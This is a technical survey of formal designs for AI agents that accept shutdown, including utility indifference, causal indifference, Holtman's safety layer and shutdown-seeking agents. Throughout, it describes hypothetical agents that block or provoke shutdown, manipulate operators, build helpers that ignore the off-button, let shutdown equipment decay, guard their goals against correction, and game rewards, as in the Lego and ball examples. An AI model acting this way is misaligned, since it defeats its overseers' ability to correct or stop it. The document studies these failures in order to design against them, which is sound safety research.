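# Formal designs for AI agents that accept shutdown: the alternatives to utility indifference

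## The shutdown problem and where utility indifference fell short

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when people tell it to, does not try to prevent or cause that instruction, and otherwise pursues its task competently. It belongs to the part of AI safety theory closest to decision theory. Most work on it uses small mathematical models. A researcher describes an agent with an off-button, proposes a rule for how the agent values outcomes, and works out how the agent would then act.

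Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its present form in *Corrigibility*. Their broader interest was corrigibility itself, the property of tolerating or assisting correction by one's programmers. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and stays correctable as it rewrites its own code or builds other systems. Shutdown is about the crudest form of correction, so they used it as a test case small enough for proofs. They did not expect anyone to use the resulting formulas in a real machine with a shutdown button. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, still describes an agent stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

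The difficulty comes from the way these models represent goals. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. Under almost any such function, a running agent can score more than a halted one, so it has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct. Adding a shutdown routine to the code does not solve the problem. *Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that searches for ways to make paperclips. If the agent understands that the routine will reduce the number of paperclips it makes, and can edit its own code, it will delete the routine. Soares and colleagues thought penalties for deception or for guarding the button were no better. An agent under such penalties still has its reason to resist, and now also has a reason to search for forms of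 resistance that the penalty does not cover.

Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usefulness of staying on for many goals does not by itself show that agents will resist shutdown even when their acts would lead to existential catastrophe. He argues that this conclusion needs further assumptions about what else the agents value, and that nobody has adequately defended them. He mainly objects to using the shutdown problem as an argument for existential risk. The design question still matters if he is right, though he also thinks the proposed technical solutions considerably reduce performance.

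### Two moves and a button

In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes their choice and acts again. The first action can be anything the agent can do, such as doing its work, cutting a cable, charming the programmers, or building another machine, and it can change the probability that they press the button. In the second action, the agent either shuts down or continues.

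The programmers start with two utility functions. One, here called T, scores the task; it is their first stab at saying what they want, and they do not fully trust it. The other, S, rewards shutting down. The puzzle is to combine T and S into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. If the programmers press the button, U makes shutting down the agent's best action.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
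3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U gives the agent reason to build other agents, or successors to itself, only if those too obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises T.

Later writers have either shortened this list or kept it whole. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024), whose theorems extend the difficulty beyond utility maximisers, uses a three-part statement that leaves out the fourth requirement. Thorstad drops the third, arguing that an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to convert goals into corrigible ones and measures it against the original five requirements. It claims to meet four of them outright and the one about new agents through an extension. The informal definition of corrigibility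 includes repairing a broken button, but the five requirements do not, an omission that matters below.

A made-up example makes the requirements concrete. An agent has four options for its first move, and it halts if anyone presses the shutdown button.

*Illustration: four first moves and what each pays on the task*

| First move | Pays if unpressed | Pays if pressed | Chance of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
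| Plain work | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Block the button (costs 1) | 9 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Provoke a press (costs 1) | 9 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Build a helper agent that ignores the button | 11 | 11 | 0.5 |

A helper agent is a separate AI or automated process that the first agent creates. This one keeps working after the first agent halts, so its value is the same in both columns.

A plain maximiser of task utility calculates expected utilities of 5, 8, 0 and 11 for the four options, so it builds the helper. If it cannot build one, it blocks the button, because cutting the risk of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 adds more expected utility than the 1 unit lost by blocking.

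If the programmers add a fixed reward of 20 for halting after the shutdown button is pressed, plain work scores 15, blocking the press 10 and provoking one 18, so the agent now spends its effort on getting someone to press. Soares and colleagues prove in general that too low a reward for shutdown makes it worth accepting some loss to prevent a press, and too high a reward makes it worth accepting some loss to cause one. Setting the reward too high is the more alarming mistake, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to frighten the programmers into pressing it.

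A reward of exactly 10 would balance the first three options, with plain work at 10 and the two manipulations at 9. To keep that balance, the reward has to change with the agent's expectations. If the agent wins a lottery, its prospects on the task improve, so 10 is too little and the agent has reason to guard the button again. After a run of bad luck, it has reason to press the button.

### Paying the agent not to care

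Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed a reward that changes in this way. In his scenario, a person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI if it shows any sign of defecting. A clever AI would seize the explosives or win over the person before defecting. Armstrong proposed altering the AI's utility function so that it values the worlds where the explosives go off, on average, exactly as much as the worlds where they do not. The AI would then have no reason to interfere with the detonator. The method is appealing because designers don't need to understand the AI's goals. They only need to be able to calculate the expected value of its utility function and add a correction.

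Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to the two-move model. Write *a* for the agent's first action. The combined utility function is

U = T, if nobody presses the button
U = S + f(*a*), if somebody does

and the compensating term is

f(*a*) = E[T | no press, *a*] − E[S | press, *a*].

E[T | no press, *a*] is the average task utility the agent expects after action *a*, counting only the futures in which nobody presses the button. The first half of f is a bonus that makes up for what the agent would have earned had it kept running, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second half subtracts whatever the agent expects to earn from shutting down, so the agent has no reason to cause a press either.

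Once somebody has pressed the button, the first action is in the past, so f(*a*) is a constant. Adding a constant to every option doesn't change which one is best, so the agent maximises S and halts, which meets the first requirement. Before the press, the two branches of U have the same expected value for every action, by construction. The expected value of an action is therefore E[T | no press, *a*], whatever the probability of a press. The agent acts like a task maximiser that is certain nobody will ever press the button.

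In the illustration, this means reading only the column for the unpressed case. Under utility indifference, plain work scores 10. Blocking and provoking have both dropped below it, to 9, because each subtracts 1 from the score and adds nothing. The helper still scores highest, at 11.

The formula is sensitive to details. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) mainly criticizes a rival design in which the agent learns what a human wants, but it also tries a naive version of the formula. This version compensates the agent with what it would expect to receive once it has already reached the point where the button applies. The agent can therefore gain by avoiding such points or by turning itself into an agent with no button. *Double Corrigibility*, a post that its author later marked as obsolete, describes a different flaw. The compensation depends on the agent's own probability estimates,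 so an agent that expects its goals to be changed can gain by tampering with those estimates beforehand. The post proposed adding a second compensation for changes to the estimates.

### Costs that the compensation refunds

The helper option still scores 11 if the programmers write a penalty into S, such as minus 10 if anything is still running after a press. The compensating term for that option becomes 11 − (−10) = 21, so after a press the agent expects −10 + 21 = 11. A penalty of a million would be cancelled in the same way, because the minus sign in f increases the bonus by whatever S subtracts. The Arbital article traces the flaw to an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein and draws from it a rule of thumb: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

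Soares and colleagues state the result as a theorem. If one action is even slightly better than another for the task, the agent takes it, no matter how much worse it is for shutdown. They imagine an agent that runs a construction site and will write the software controlling its heavy machinery. The agent could make the software halt the machines safely when someone presses the button, but it won't spend even a minute programming this, because that minute would set back the task and a safe halt has no net value to the agent. Likewise, it has no reason to keep its shutdown routine when it rewrites its own code.

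They trace this to a conflict between two of their own requirements. A pure task maximiser does not care whether its helpers can be stopped, so an agent that behaves exactly like one before the shutdown button is pressed cannot care either. The fifth requirement therefore has to be weakened, but it is not obvious by how much. They add that a later version of the method, also by Armstrong, avoids the problem with helpers but leaves the agent acting on false beliefs and taking bad gambles.

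Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, identify another failure: the agent has no incentive to preserve equipment that serves only for shutdown. Suppose an annual inspection of the button lowers the agent's score from 10 to 9 in the unpressed case, the only one that counts. The agent skips the inspection and the button rusts. The informal definition includes a repair clause, but the five requirements omit it, so a design could satisfy all five while its off-switch slowly stopped working. This is perhaps the easiest of the failures here to picture in an ordinary machine, because it requires no scheming.

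### Managing the news

The other weakness lies in the phrase "given no press". Suppose a project is worth 10 if it goes well and 2 if it goes badly, with equal chance. If the agent leaves the button alone, presses are unrelated to how the project turns out, so the average value given no press is 6. Now suppose the agent builds a device that presses the button whenever the project goes badly, and nobody else presses it. The button then goes unpressed only when the project goes well, so the average value given no press rises to 10.

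The device does not improve the project, which still fails half the time, and the agent now also shuts down when it fails. But when the button is pressed, the compensating term gives the agent the utility it expects when the button is not pressed. With the device, the button stays unpressed only when the project succeeds, so that expected utility is higher. The agent would therefore give up any amount of utility less than 4 to have the device.

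In Soares and colleagues' version, a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails raises the agent's expected payoff from 5 to 10. They call this "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used to criticise decision rules that favour acts for being good signs rather than for having good effects. The arm violates the third requirement. If the programmers tend to press the button whenever the agent receives what it counts as good news, the agent also has reason to violate the second requirement by stopping them. An agent with no access to its button can still get the programmers to press it by committing itself to doing damage whenever things go badly.

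Arbital gives a larger example for a closely related rule, which assigns fixed weights to the two button states. An asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth. The agent seizes the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The Earth is now safe in the futures where nobody presses the button, and the agent counts this as progress against the asteroid.

### Setting the button by hand

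When the agent conditions on "no press", it considers every future that might follow an action, discards those in which the button is pressed, and averages the value of the rest. Its device raises that average by changing which futures are discarded.

An intervention, written do(X = x), instead sets a variable by hand in a causal model, so that nothing upstream of it, including the agent's own acts, affects it. Pushing a barometer's needle down with a finger gives no reason to expect rain, although seeing it fall on its own does. Under do(no press), the calculation includes all the futures and keeps the button unpressed in each of them, whatever the device would have done. The project still fails in half of them, so the average is 6 without the device and 6 minus the cost of the parts with it, and the agent no longer has a reason to build it.

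Soares and colleagues had guessed that some counterfactual reasoning like this might help. Arbital credits the proposal to Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, and Taylor's *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) describes one way to build it. A hidden three-sided die controls an invisible mechanism, which very rarely holds the button up, equally rarely forces it down, and otherwise does nothing. The agent cannot see the die, and it earns task utility only in the first case and shutdown utility only in the second. Pushing or guarding the button therefore makes no difference in the only cases where the agent earns utility.

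Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) give a more everyday version in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. A robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to adults, but it later earns rewards for selling drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband. One attendee in a hundred, chosen at random, has to show identification to a human. If the drinks reward counts only for these attendees and depends on what their identification shows, the robot goes back to giving wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults, because it can't influence who is checked or how old they are.

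The resulting method is causal indifference: the agent plans for both button states but treats each as set by intervention, out of its own reach. In the form that Carey and Everitt give it, the agent chooses the course of action that maximises

E[T | do(no press)] + E[S | do(press)].

The sum has no compensating term and no minus sign, so nothing cancels a penalty written into S. With the penalty of 10 for anything still running after a press, plain work scores 10 in the first half of the sum and loses nothing in the second. Blocking and provoking score 9 each. The helper scores 11 but loses 10 because it is still running after the press, which leaves 1.

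*Illustration: how three designs score the four first moves*

| Design | Plain work | Block the button | Provoke a press | Build the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximiser | 5 | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| Utility indifference | 10 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Causal indifference, penalty 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Only the last design chooses plain work, and that result depends on the size of the penalty. Any penalty above 1 works here, but with a penalty of a half the agent would choose the helper again, and outside a toy example nobody knows in advance how much an unstoppable helper might be worth to the agent. Designers also can't solve this safely by making the penalty enormous. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. They also point out that "still running" leaves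 a lot unspecified. An agent halfway through putting up a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of the machinery at once, but if it dismantled the site first, parts of the agent might stay active for days.

Causal indifference also only partly meets the fifth requirement. The agent hedges because it gives weight to both button states. Taylor notes that it will gather resources before the possible press and put off important decisions until it knows whether the button has been pressed. A pure task maximiser confident of staying on would start the task immediately.

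### What lies upstream of the press

An agent that treats the shutdown button's state as set by an outside intervention has no incentive to influence what would ordinarily determine that state. This removes its incentive to block the button or provoke the programmers into pressing it, but also its incentive to do some things the programmers want, such as telling them what it is doing.

Causal indifference only partly solves the maintenance problem. A causally indifferent agent has reason to maintain whatever has to work after a press, such as its own halting routine or the brakes on the machinery, because its calculation includes a press and penalises whatever fails to stop. Whether it has reason to maintain the rest of the shutdown system depends largely on what the designer models as "the button". If the model's variable is the signal that reaches the agent, then the cable carrying the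 signal lies upstream. The intervention supplies the signal whether or not the cable is intact, so the agent may let the cable deteriorate.

Carey and Everitt illustrate the point about information with a case in which both kinds of indifference fail. An operator is equally likely to prefer that the agent shut down or that it continue. Without interference, the operator asks for shutdown exactly when they prefer it, but after manipulation they may fail to ask. If manipulation brings any gain on the task, an agent designed with either method will manipulate the operator. The agent then obeys every instruction it receives, yet the operator's expected utility is minus a quarter, which is worse than if the agent had halted. Carey and Everitt's formal guarantees for the two methods rest on assumptions that exclude such cases.

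Taylor's own two objections concern the agent's beliefs. The first is that the agent plans as if the button's state had no connection with anyone's intention to press it. Someone with ordinary beliefs could offer it bets that make sense only on that assumption, and it would accept them and lose. The second objection is more serious. In some of the futures where the button stays up, people have pushed it, seen it fail, and tried to stop the agent another way, such as with bombs, which is Taylor's example. These futures are bad for the task, so the agent has reason to prevent the second attempt, for instance by manipulating people before they make it. Instructing everyone not to use bombs when the button fails would remove the incentive, but Taylor thought that fix brittle and unrealistic. Both problems arise because the agent ignores the ordinary worlds in which the hidden mechanism does nothing,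 which account for nearly all of the real probability. Taylor thought a form of indifference without the causal counterfactual would be better, but was quite unsure whether one exists.

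## Holtman's safety layer: a corrected utility function that the agent protects

Under utility indifference as Soares and colleagues wrote it, the agent had no reason to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2020; first version 2019) tried to fix this while keeping the compensating reward. Holtman presents his design as a safety layer for any agent that maximises a utility function, however complicated. The layer changes that function so that the agent accepts correction. He claims that the resulting agent meets all five of the 2015 requirements, plus a sixth that he adds.

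The design is still an indifference method, and Holtman lists it as one in his own literature survey. It differs from the 2015 formula mainly in that it calculates the compensation from a different starting point and treats the agent's goals as a part of the world that the agent can damage or protect.

### Why an agent guards its goals

In the 2015 model, the utility function is outside the world the agent acts in, so nothing that happens can alter it and the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman calls such agents Platonic. In his own model, the agent's goals are data stored in its computer. The agent could rewrite that data, a hacker could corrupt it, or an animal could destroy it by chewing the wiring.

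Holtman scores behaviour one time step at a time. A reward function gives each step a number, and the agent's utility is the sum of these numbers, with later steps counting for less. In his simulations each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The value of a world state *x*, judged by a reward function r, is

V(r, *x*) = E[r(this step) + 0.9 × V(r, next state)].

Throughout the calculation, the agent evaluates the future with the same reward function r. But it expects its behaviour at each future step to follow whichever reward function is in its computer by then, which may not be r.

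This is enough to produce a drive for self-protection. Suppose the agent's current reward function favours petrol cars and it considers rewriting the function to favour electric ones. After the change it would build electric cars. The agent makes the decision using its current function, which scores that future lower, so it doesn't make the change. It is indifferent to changes that make no practical difference. In one simulation, it is indifferent to raising the reward for an electric car from 1 to 1.5, because a petrol car still gives a reward of 2 and it would keep building those. It avoids raising the reward for an electric car to 2 or more.

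An agent's drive to protect its reward function normally makes it resist correction. Holtman proposes writing the shutdown behaviour and its compensation into that function, so that the agent protects them along with the rest of it. In *New paper*, his announcement of the work, Holtman explains that such an agent may know exactly how to disable its safety layer and still have no motive to do it.

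### The car factory

Holtman's running example is an agent in charge of a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby, which moves the public's decision about petrol cars earlier or later. If the agent doesn't lobby, people finish deliberating after the sixth step and press a button that means "stop making petrol cars". The agent's reward for each petrol car is 2 before the button press and −2 after it. The reward for each electric car is always 1. Holtman suggests reading the button press as a new law and the rewards as profit margins.

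Without a correction, the agent obeys the button, since only electric cars add to its utility after a press. But a step of petrol production is worth 20 and a step of electric production only 10, so each step of delay gains the agent up to 10, while lobbying means making one fewer car. The agent lobbies for delay at every nonzero level of lobbying power Holtman tried. When one act of lobbying can delay the press by two steps, nobody presses the button during the run.

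One remedy is to adjust the rewards. If the reward for an electric car after the press is exactly 2, a press no longer changes how much reward the agent gets, and the agent stops lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. As with the fixed shutdown reward in the two-move model, only one exact value works, and somebody must find it before the agent starts. If people instead choose the value when they press the button, the agent has reason to lobby them about that choice.

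### The correction terms

Holtman has the agent work out the balance itself, at the moment of the press. Write T for the task reward in one time step and S for the reward that applies after a press. In the factory these differ only in what a petrol car pays. The complete reward function R is

R = T + g, before the press
R = S + f, in the first step after the press
R = S, from then on

and the compensating term is

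f(*x*) = V_T(*x*) − V_S(*x*).

Here *x* is the state of the world just after the button is pressed. V_T(*x*) is the utility that an agent maximising T + g would get from then on, measured by T + g. V_S(*x*) is the utility that an agent maximising S would get from then on, measured by S. The term g is a penalty for losing the means of shutdown and is zero for now.

If the factory ran forever, ten petrol cars a step would be worth 20 + 18 + 16.2 + … = 200, and ten electric cars a step would be worth 100. The compensation f when the button is pressed is therefore 200 − 100 = 100. The agent then earns 100 from electric cars and 100 from the compensation, the same 200 it would have earned by continuing to make petrol cars.

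As with the 2015 formula, the agent acts before the press like a maximiser of T + g that will never have to stop, and after the press it maximises S. In the simulations, the corrected agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for the other nineteen, and it never lobbies at any level of lobbying power shown.

The correction also removes the agent's incentive to learn about the people in charge of the button. In the discussion of his announcement, Holtman points out that even an agent that suspects a press is coming has no reason to find out why, because it could use that knowledge only to stop the press or bring it forward, and it gains nothing from either.

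The 2015 formula uses what the agent expected before its first move, "given no press", which discards the futures where the button is pressed. Holtman starts from the world in which the press has already occurred, so he has no futures to discard. He reproduced the mechanical arm of Soares and colleagues in his simulator. The agent may gamble a step's production for double or nothing, and if the agent loses, an arm presses the button. With the 2015 formula, the agent gambles at every chance of winning that he tried, down to 30%. With Holtman's correction, it refuses below even odds, is indifferent at even odds, and gambles above them. The corrected agent therefore neither seeks nor avoids the arm, and when it takes a good bet and loses, it causes a press.

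Holtman also found that the older formula fails when an agent is certain the button will be pressed. The agent then gives "no press" a probability of zero, and an average over impossible futures is undefined. The agent in his simulator constantly runs into this problem because it predicts its world perfectly.

In the paper, Holtman attributes part of the 2015 failure to the Platonic model, an explanation he has since mostly withdrawn. He now thinks Soares and colleagues failed because they used a conditional probability where they needed a causal counterfactual. That brings his design close to causal indifference, except that it still subtracts the utility the agent would get from shutting down.

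The safety layer reduces the agent's performance. In simulations, the agent can pause production to build an improved petrol line. If its last chance to do so is the step just before the button press, it builds the line even though it knows when the press will come and will never use the line. It also passes up a line that would make 15 electric cars a step instead of 10 after the press, because before the press it values making ten petrol cars more than building that line. *Corrigibility Transformation* says that earlier work did not specify goals that are both corrigible and competitive, and these simulations show how Holtman's agent could perform worse than one that plans ahead.

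### Keeping the means of shutdown

Because f subtracts V_S, it compensates the agent for any loss in the utility it can expect after a press, just as the 2015 formula does. Holtman shows this with a fault that will disable electric car production at the tenth step. The agent can prevent the fault at the third step, but doing so means making one fewer car. With g set to zero, the agent doesn't prevent it. It makes petrol cars until the press, electric cars for three steps, and then nothing for the rest of the run.

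The term g is Holtman's remedy. At each step, the agent calculates how much an agent pursuing only S could earn from the current state. If the result is below a threshold, which Holtman sets at 5, the agent incurs a penalty of 10,000. Because g is part of the task reward, the penalty also enters V_T, and f can't compensate for it. With g in place, the agent gives up the one car and prevents the fault.

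Holtman rejects a critic's suggestion that this penalty gives the agent a reason to press the button. The definitions support him. The penalty applies equally in the actual future before a press and in the imagined future that V_T describes after one, so the timing of the press doesn't affect the penalty.

Holtman adds the property that g provides to the 2015 list as a sixth requirement. The agent must have reason to maintain the sensors and actuators that it needs to shut down with at least minimal success. This covers part of the repair clause that the original five requirements left out, since it protects the brakes on the machinery but not the shutdown button. To handle failures of the button, Holtman has a control centre regularly send the agent signed messages that permit it to continue its task. The agent treats their absence as a button press, so it stops if the cable rusts through.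 To get around this, the agent would have to forge the messages by breaking the encryption or stealing the key from the centre.

### What the proofs assume

The agent in the proofs sees the whole state of the world and knows exactly how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Holtman argues that the results also hold for an agent that learns, as long as its estimates are consistent enough with one another.

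The main proofs also make a stronger assumption, that the agent's best action always leaves its reward function intact, so they take successful self-protection for granted. Holtman acknowledges that this excludes some worlds. In one, an Unstoppable Weasel chews through the agent's wiring, and no design could remain corrigible. In another, a Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its compensating term. The agent refuses an offer of four cars but accepts six, after which it starts lobbying.

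Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function makes Holtman's agent demand more cars before it accepts such a change. It then refuses an offer of 5,004 cars and accepts one of 5,006. With a very large penalty, the agent might devote a lot of resources to shielding its computer from meteorites, and anyone who threatened to tamper with its goals, even implausibly, could extort cars from it.

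Holtman found that he could not complete a proof without also assuming that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function the agent's computer contains. If something can react, the agent has reason to build a device that reads the computer and wrecks electric car production if it finds only S there. The device never goes off in reality, because the computer always contains the whole of R. But V_S describes an imagined agent whose computer contains only S. For that agent the device does go off, so V_S falls and f rises, which gives the real agent a larger bonus. Since an early bonus is worth more than a late one, the real agent then lobbies to have the button pressed sooner.

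Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. His first defence is to put shielding and noise generators around the computer. His second is a revised f, in which the imagined agent keeps R in its computer while acting on S, so the device has nothing to detect. The revision closes the loophole and lets him drop the assumption. The loophole is a new case of the problem Arbital warned about in its rule against minus signs.

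It is unclear whether anyone could add the layer to a trained model. In the discussion of the announcement, another researcher objected that training gives poor control over which goals a model ends up with, and that a finished model may be too opaque to modify. Holtman said he would prefer to add the layer after training, by a software transformation. He thought this would be easiest for systems that visibly search through options and score them, but was unsure whether or how it could work for a neural network.

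### Machines that ignore the button

In 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher with a rival design, disputed that Holtman had met the fourth requirement, which concerns building other agents. He argued that before the shutdown button is pressed, the agent acts like a task maximiser that expects to remain one. It should therefore prefer to build machines that keep working after the button is pressed, because they will do better on the task than machines that stop.

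A defender of the paper replied that the simulator shows the opposite. With f alone the agent is indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable helpers, and with g it builds the stoppable kind. Wentworth answered with a test case in which the agent makes one choice and then has nothing more to do. It can build a machine that makes one petrol car per step forever, or a machine that makes petrol cars until someone presses the button and then switches to electric ones by itself. He predicted that an agent with f alone would choose the machine that ignores the button, but he was less sure about an agent with g.

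The paper's definitions are precise enough to settle most of this by hand, and they show that the two sides had different machines in mind. The helper agent in Holtman's simulation stops when the main agent sends it a signal; it does not watch the button itself. After a press, the main agent works for S and sends that signal. But V_T is calculated for a main agent that keeps working for the task and never sends it. In that case the stoppable helper makes as many petrol cars as the unstoppable one, so the main agent is indifferent between them, as the defender said.

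Wentworth's second machine reads the button directly. V_T starts from a world in which somebody has already pressed the button, so even in the imagined future this machine switches to electric cars and yields 10 from then on, while the machine that ignores the button yields 20. With f alone, the agent therefore strictly prefers the machine that ignores the button, as Wentworth predicted. This preference shows that the common summary, that the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, is inexact. If it were exact, both machines would make petrol cars forever and the agent would be indifferent between them. Holtman warns that the summary fails in some corner cases.

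In Wentworth's exact case, g reverses the agent's choice. Once the agent builds the machine that ignores the button, an agent pursuing only S could expect just −20, which is below the threshold of 5, so the penalty applies in every later step. Building the other machine avoids the penalty after a press. However, g checks only whether the total exceeds the threshold. If the main agent also keeps its own production line, which could earn 100 by making electric cars after a press, the total with the machine that ignores the button is 80, and the penalty never applies.

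*Illustration: what an agent with f, g and its own ten-car line expects to earn from the press onwards, if the factory runs forever and the press is a few steps away*

| Extra machine | Makes one car a step | Makes ten cars a step |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores everyone | 220 | 400, less 10,000 a step |
| Stops when the main agent signals | 220 | 400 |
| Reads the button and switches to electric | 210 | 300 |

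Holtman's simulation belongs in the right-hand column, where the helper makes ten cars a step and g works as he describes. In the left-hand column, the agent has no reason to avoid the machine that ignores everyone, and it prefers that machine to the one that reads the button. A higher threshold would extend the penalty to smaller machines. But if no available plan could reach the threshold, the agent would incur the penalty whatever it did, and g would no longer affect its choice.

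The defender also appealed to a proof near the end of the paper that the agent has reason to preserve S. Wentworth suspected a mistake in the proof, probably that Holtman had forgotten that f cancels whatever S contributes. The proof does include the subtracted term, but it concerns changes to the reward function inside the agent's own computer. Suppose the agent rewrites S so that it will go on making petrol cars after the press. The agent still evaluates this plan with the original S, which assigns those cars a value of −200. The compensation remains 100, because V_S is calculated for an agent with S intact. The agent therefore expects −100 if it rewrites S and 200 if it leaves S alone. A separate machine, by contrast, is part of the starting world used to calculate V_S, so any loss from damage to it lowers V_S by the same amount, and f offsets the loss.

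Holtman showed, under his assumptions, that the agent keeps its own shutdown behaviour when it modifies itself, which the 2015 formula gave it no reason to do. His argument about successors relies on that result and does not extend to autonomous machines that the agent builds elsewhere. By the paper's own definitions, the fourth requirement holds for some helpers but not others.

Holtman acknowledges a gap for helpers that work on part of a task. A machine that makes only petrol engines never produces a complete petrol car, so S doesn't count its output and g doesn't penalise it. He expects advanced agents will usually want helpers they can stop or reassign, because the agents can't be sure which subtasks they will need done later. That seems plausible, but it gives the agent control over its helpers, and an agent that has no use for a stop signal before the button is pressed may not spend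 resources on one. He also suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than the alternatives.

### Lobbying for other reasons

The compensation removes only the incentives created by the change of reward when the button is pressed. The agent will still press or disable the button if doing so helps the task in some other way. In Holtman's simulations, it does this when the side effect is 1% more cars in that step, leaves the button alone when the side effect is 1% fewer cars, and is indifferent when production stays the same. To meet the second and third requirements, Holtman therefore relies partly on engineers making the button physically hard to tamper with, and on a task reward that gives the agent no hidden incentive to interfere with it.

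In the second version of the paper, Holtman concedes more generally that the six requirements sometimes cover less than he would ideally like. His evidence is that the agent in a follow-up, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), provably satisfies all six but may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". The follow-up also moves away from shutdown as the main goal. Before an agent starts, it is very hard to design a perfectly safe way for it to halt, so Holtman would rather have S make the agent quickly accept authorised changes to T, which can then specify how to stop a particular activity.

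Holtman now considers the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved and thinks the larger problem is forcing companies to use the methods. He acknowledges that whether it is solved depends on what kind of corrigibility people want and what they would count as a solution, and says he might agree with some of the people who think it is unsolved.

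## Shutdown as the agent's only goal

Utility indifference and Holtman's safety layer both aim to make an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the shutdown button, and both need a compensating reward of exactly the right size. Another option is to make shutdown the agent's only goal. Soares and colleagues considered such agents only briefly, because an agent with that goal will try to cause its own shutdown, which their third requirement forbids. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend this design in *Shutdown-seeking AI*.

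Goldstein and Robinson propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. It would be useless if it could press the shutdown button immediately, so its designers put obstacles in the way and offer to remove them once the agent has done some work. Goldstein and Robinson call this "beneficial goal misalignment". The designers don't share the agent's goal, but people benefit from what it has to do to reach it. Most attempts to find a safe goal try to match the agent's goals to people's own, which is hard because nobody can state those precisely. Shutdown is easy to state and easy to reach, so the agent should not need dangerous means such as amassing computing power.

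Suppose the designers worry that the agent will learn to hack. They lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens to anyone who can crack its cryptographic codes, and they promise to open the safe themselves once the agent has finished its tasks. The agent then has to do the tasks unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and presses the button instead of using the skill on people. If the designers worry about internet access, they store the shutdown protocol on a website. If they worry that a robot will escape confinement, they keep it in a locked room and put a clearly marked button in the room next door. If they worry about disobedience, they give an obedient agent the goal of shutting down and then order it not to, so it can reach its goal only if it has learned to disobey.

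### A goal that is easy to state

Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits, and the first concerns training. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and designers often reward the wrong thing. In one of their examples, designers who wanted an AI to stack Lego bricks rewarded it for the height of the bottom of the second brick, and it flipped the brick over instead. In another, an AI meant to pick up a simulated ball learned to hover its hand in front of the ball so that the people judging it thought it was holding the ball.

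Shutdown looks easier to reward, because the designers could define it as computing use below some threshold, put a shutdown button in the training environment, and give a large reward for each press. The same goal would work for an agent that runs a business and for one that writes software, since only the work demanded in exchange for shutdown would differ. Utility indifference requires weighting two goals precisely against each other, which Goldstein and Robinson think would be considerably harder to train.

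The claim is plausible for the goal itself, but the designers still have to specify what work earns a shutdown and check that the agent has done it. The judges fooled by the hand in front of the ball would have opened the safe. In the forum discussion of *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, a draft that Goldstein and Robinson posted in 2023, a commenter similarly argued that an agent that must complete a task to shut down still has most of the usual alignment problems.

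Another commenter doubted the training method, arguing that a general-purpose model rewarded for pressing a button in one simple world would learn to press it in that world and ignore buttons elsewhere. Goldstein replied that designers can give goals in plain English to some newer agents, which are built around language models, and that "be shut down" is a clearer instruction than "promote human flourishing". The published paper concedes the general problem that an agent trained towards a safe goal may learn a different one.

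### Negative rewards in AIXI

A mathematical result from eight years earlier suggests a way to build the goal in more deeply. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, a model of an ideal reinforcement learner that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run. AIXI predicts its next observation by averaging over a huge class of possible environments, and in some of them no next observation ever comes. Its probabilities can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die:

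chance of death = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next observations).

If AIXI assigns one observation a probability of 0.5, another 0.3, and all others 0, the remaining 0.2 is its estimated probability of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that such an agent acts exactly as if death were a state that gives a reward of zero forever, although its design doesn't specify that reward.

Because of that fixed zero, whether the agent seeks or avoids death depends on the range of its rewards. Say an agent expects three more steps, each with a reward of 0.6. Living is worth 1.8 and dying 0, so it avoids death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −1.2 and dying is still worth 0, so it seeks death. In most models of reinforcement learning, such a shift does not change behaviour. The theorems concern a version of the agent that already knows its environment. With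 non-negative rewards, it never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death if some alternative has positive value. With negative rewards, it always takes such an action when one is available. An earlier essay, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), had suggested informally that an AIXI robot would probably kill itself if its upbringing had taught it to expect heaven, and probably not if it expected hell.

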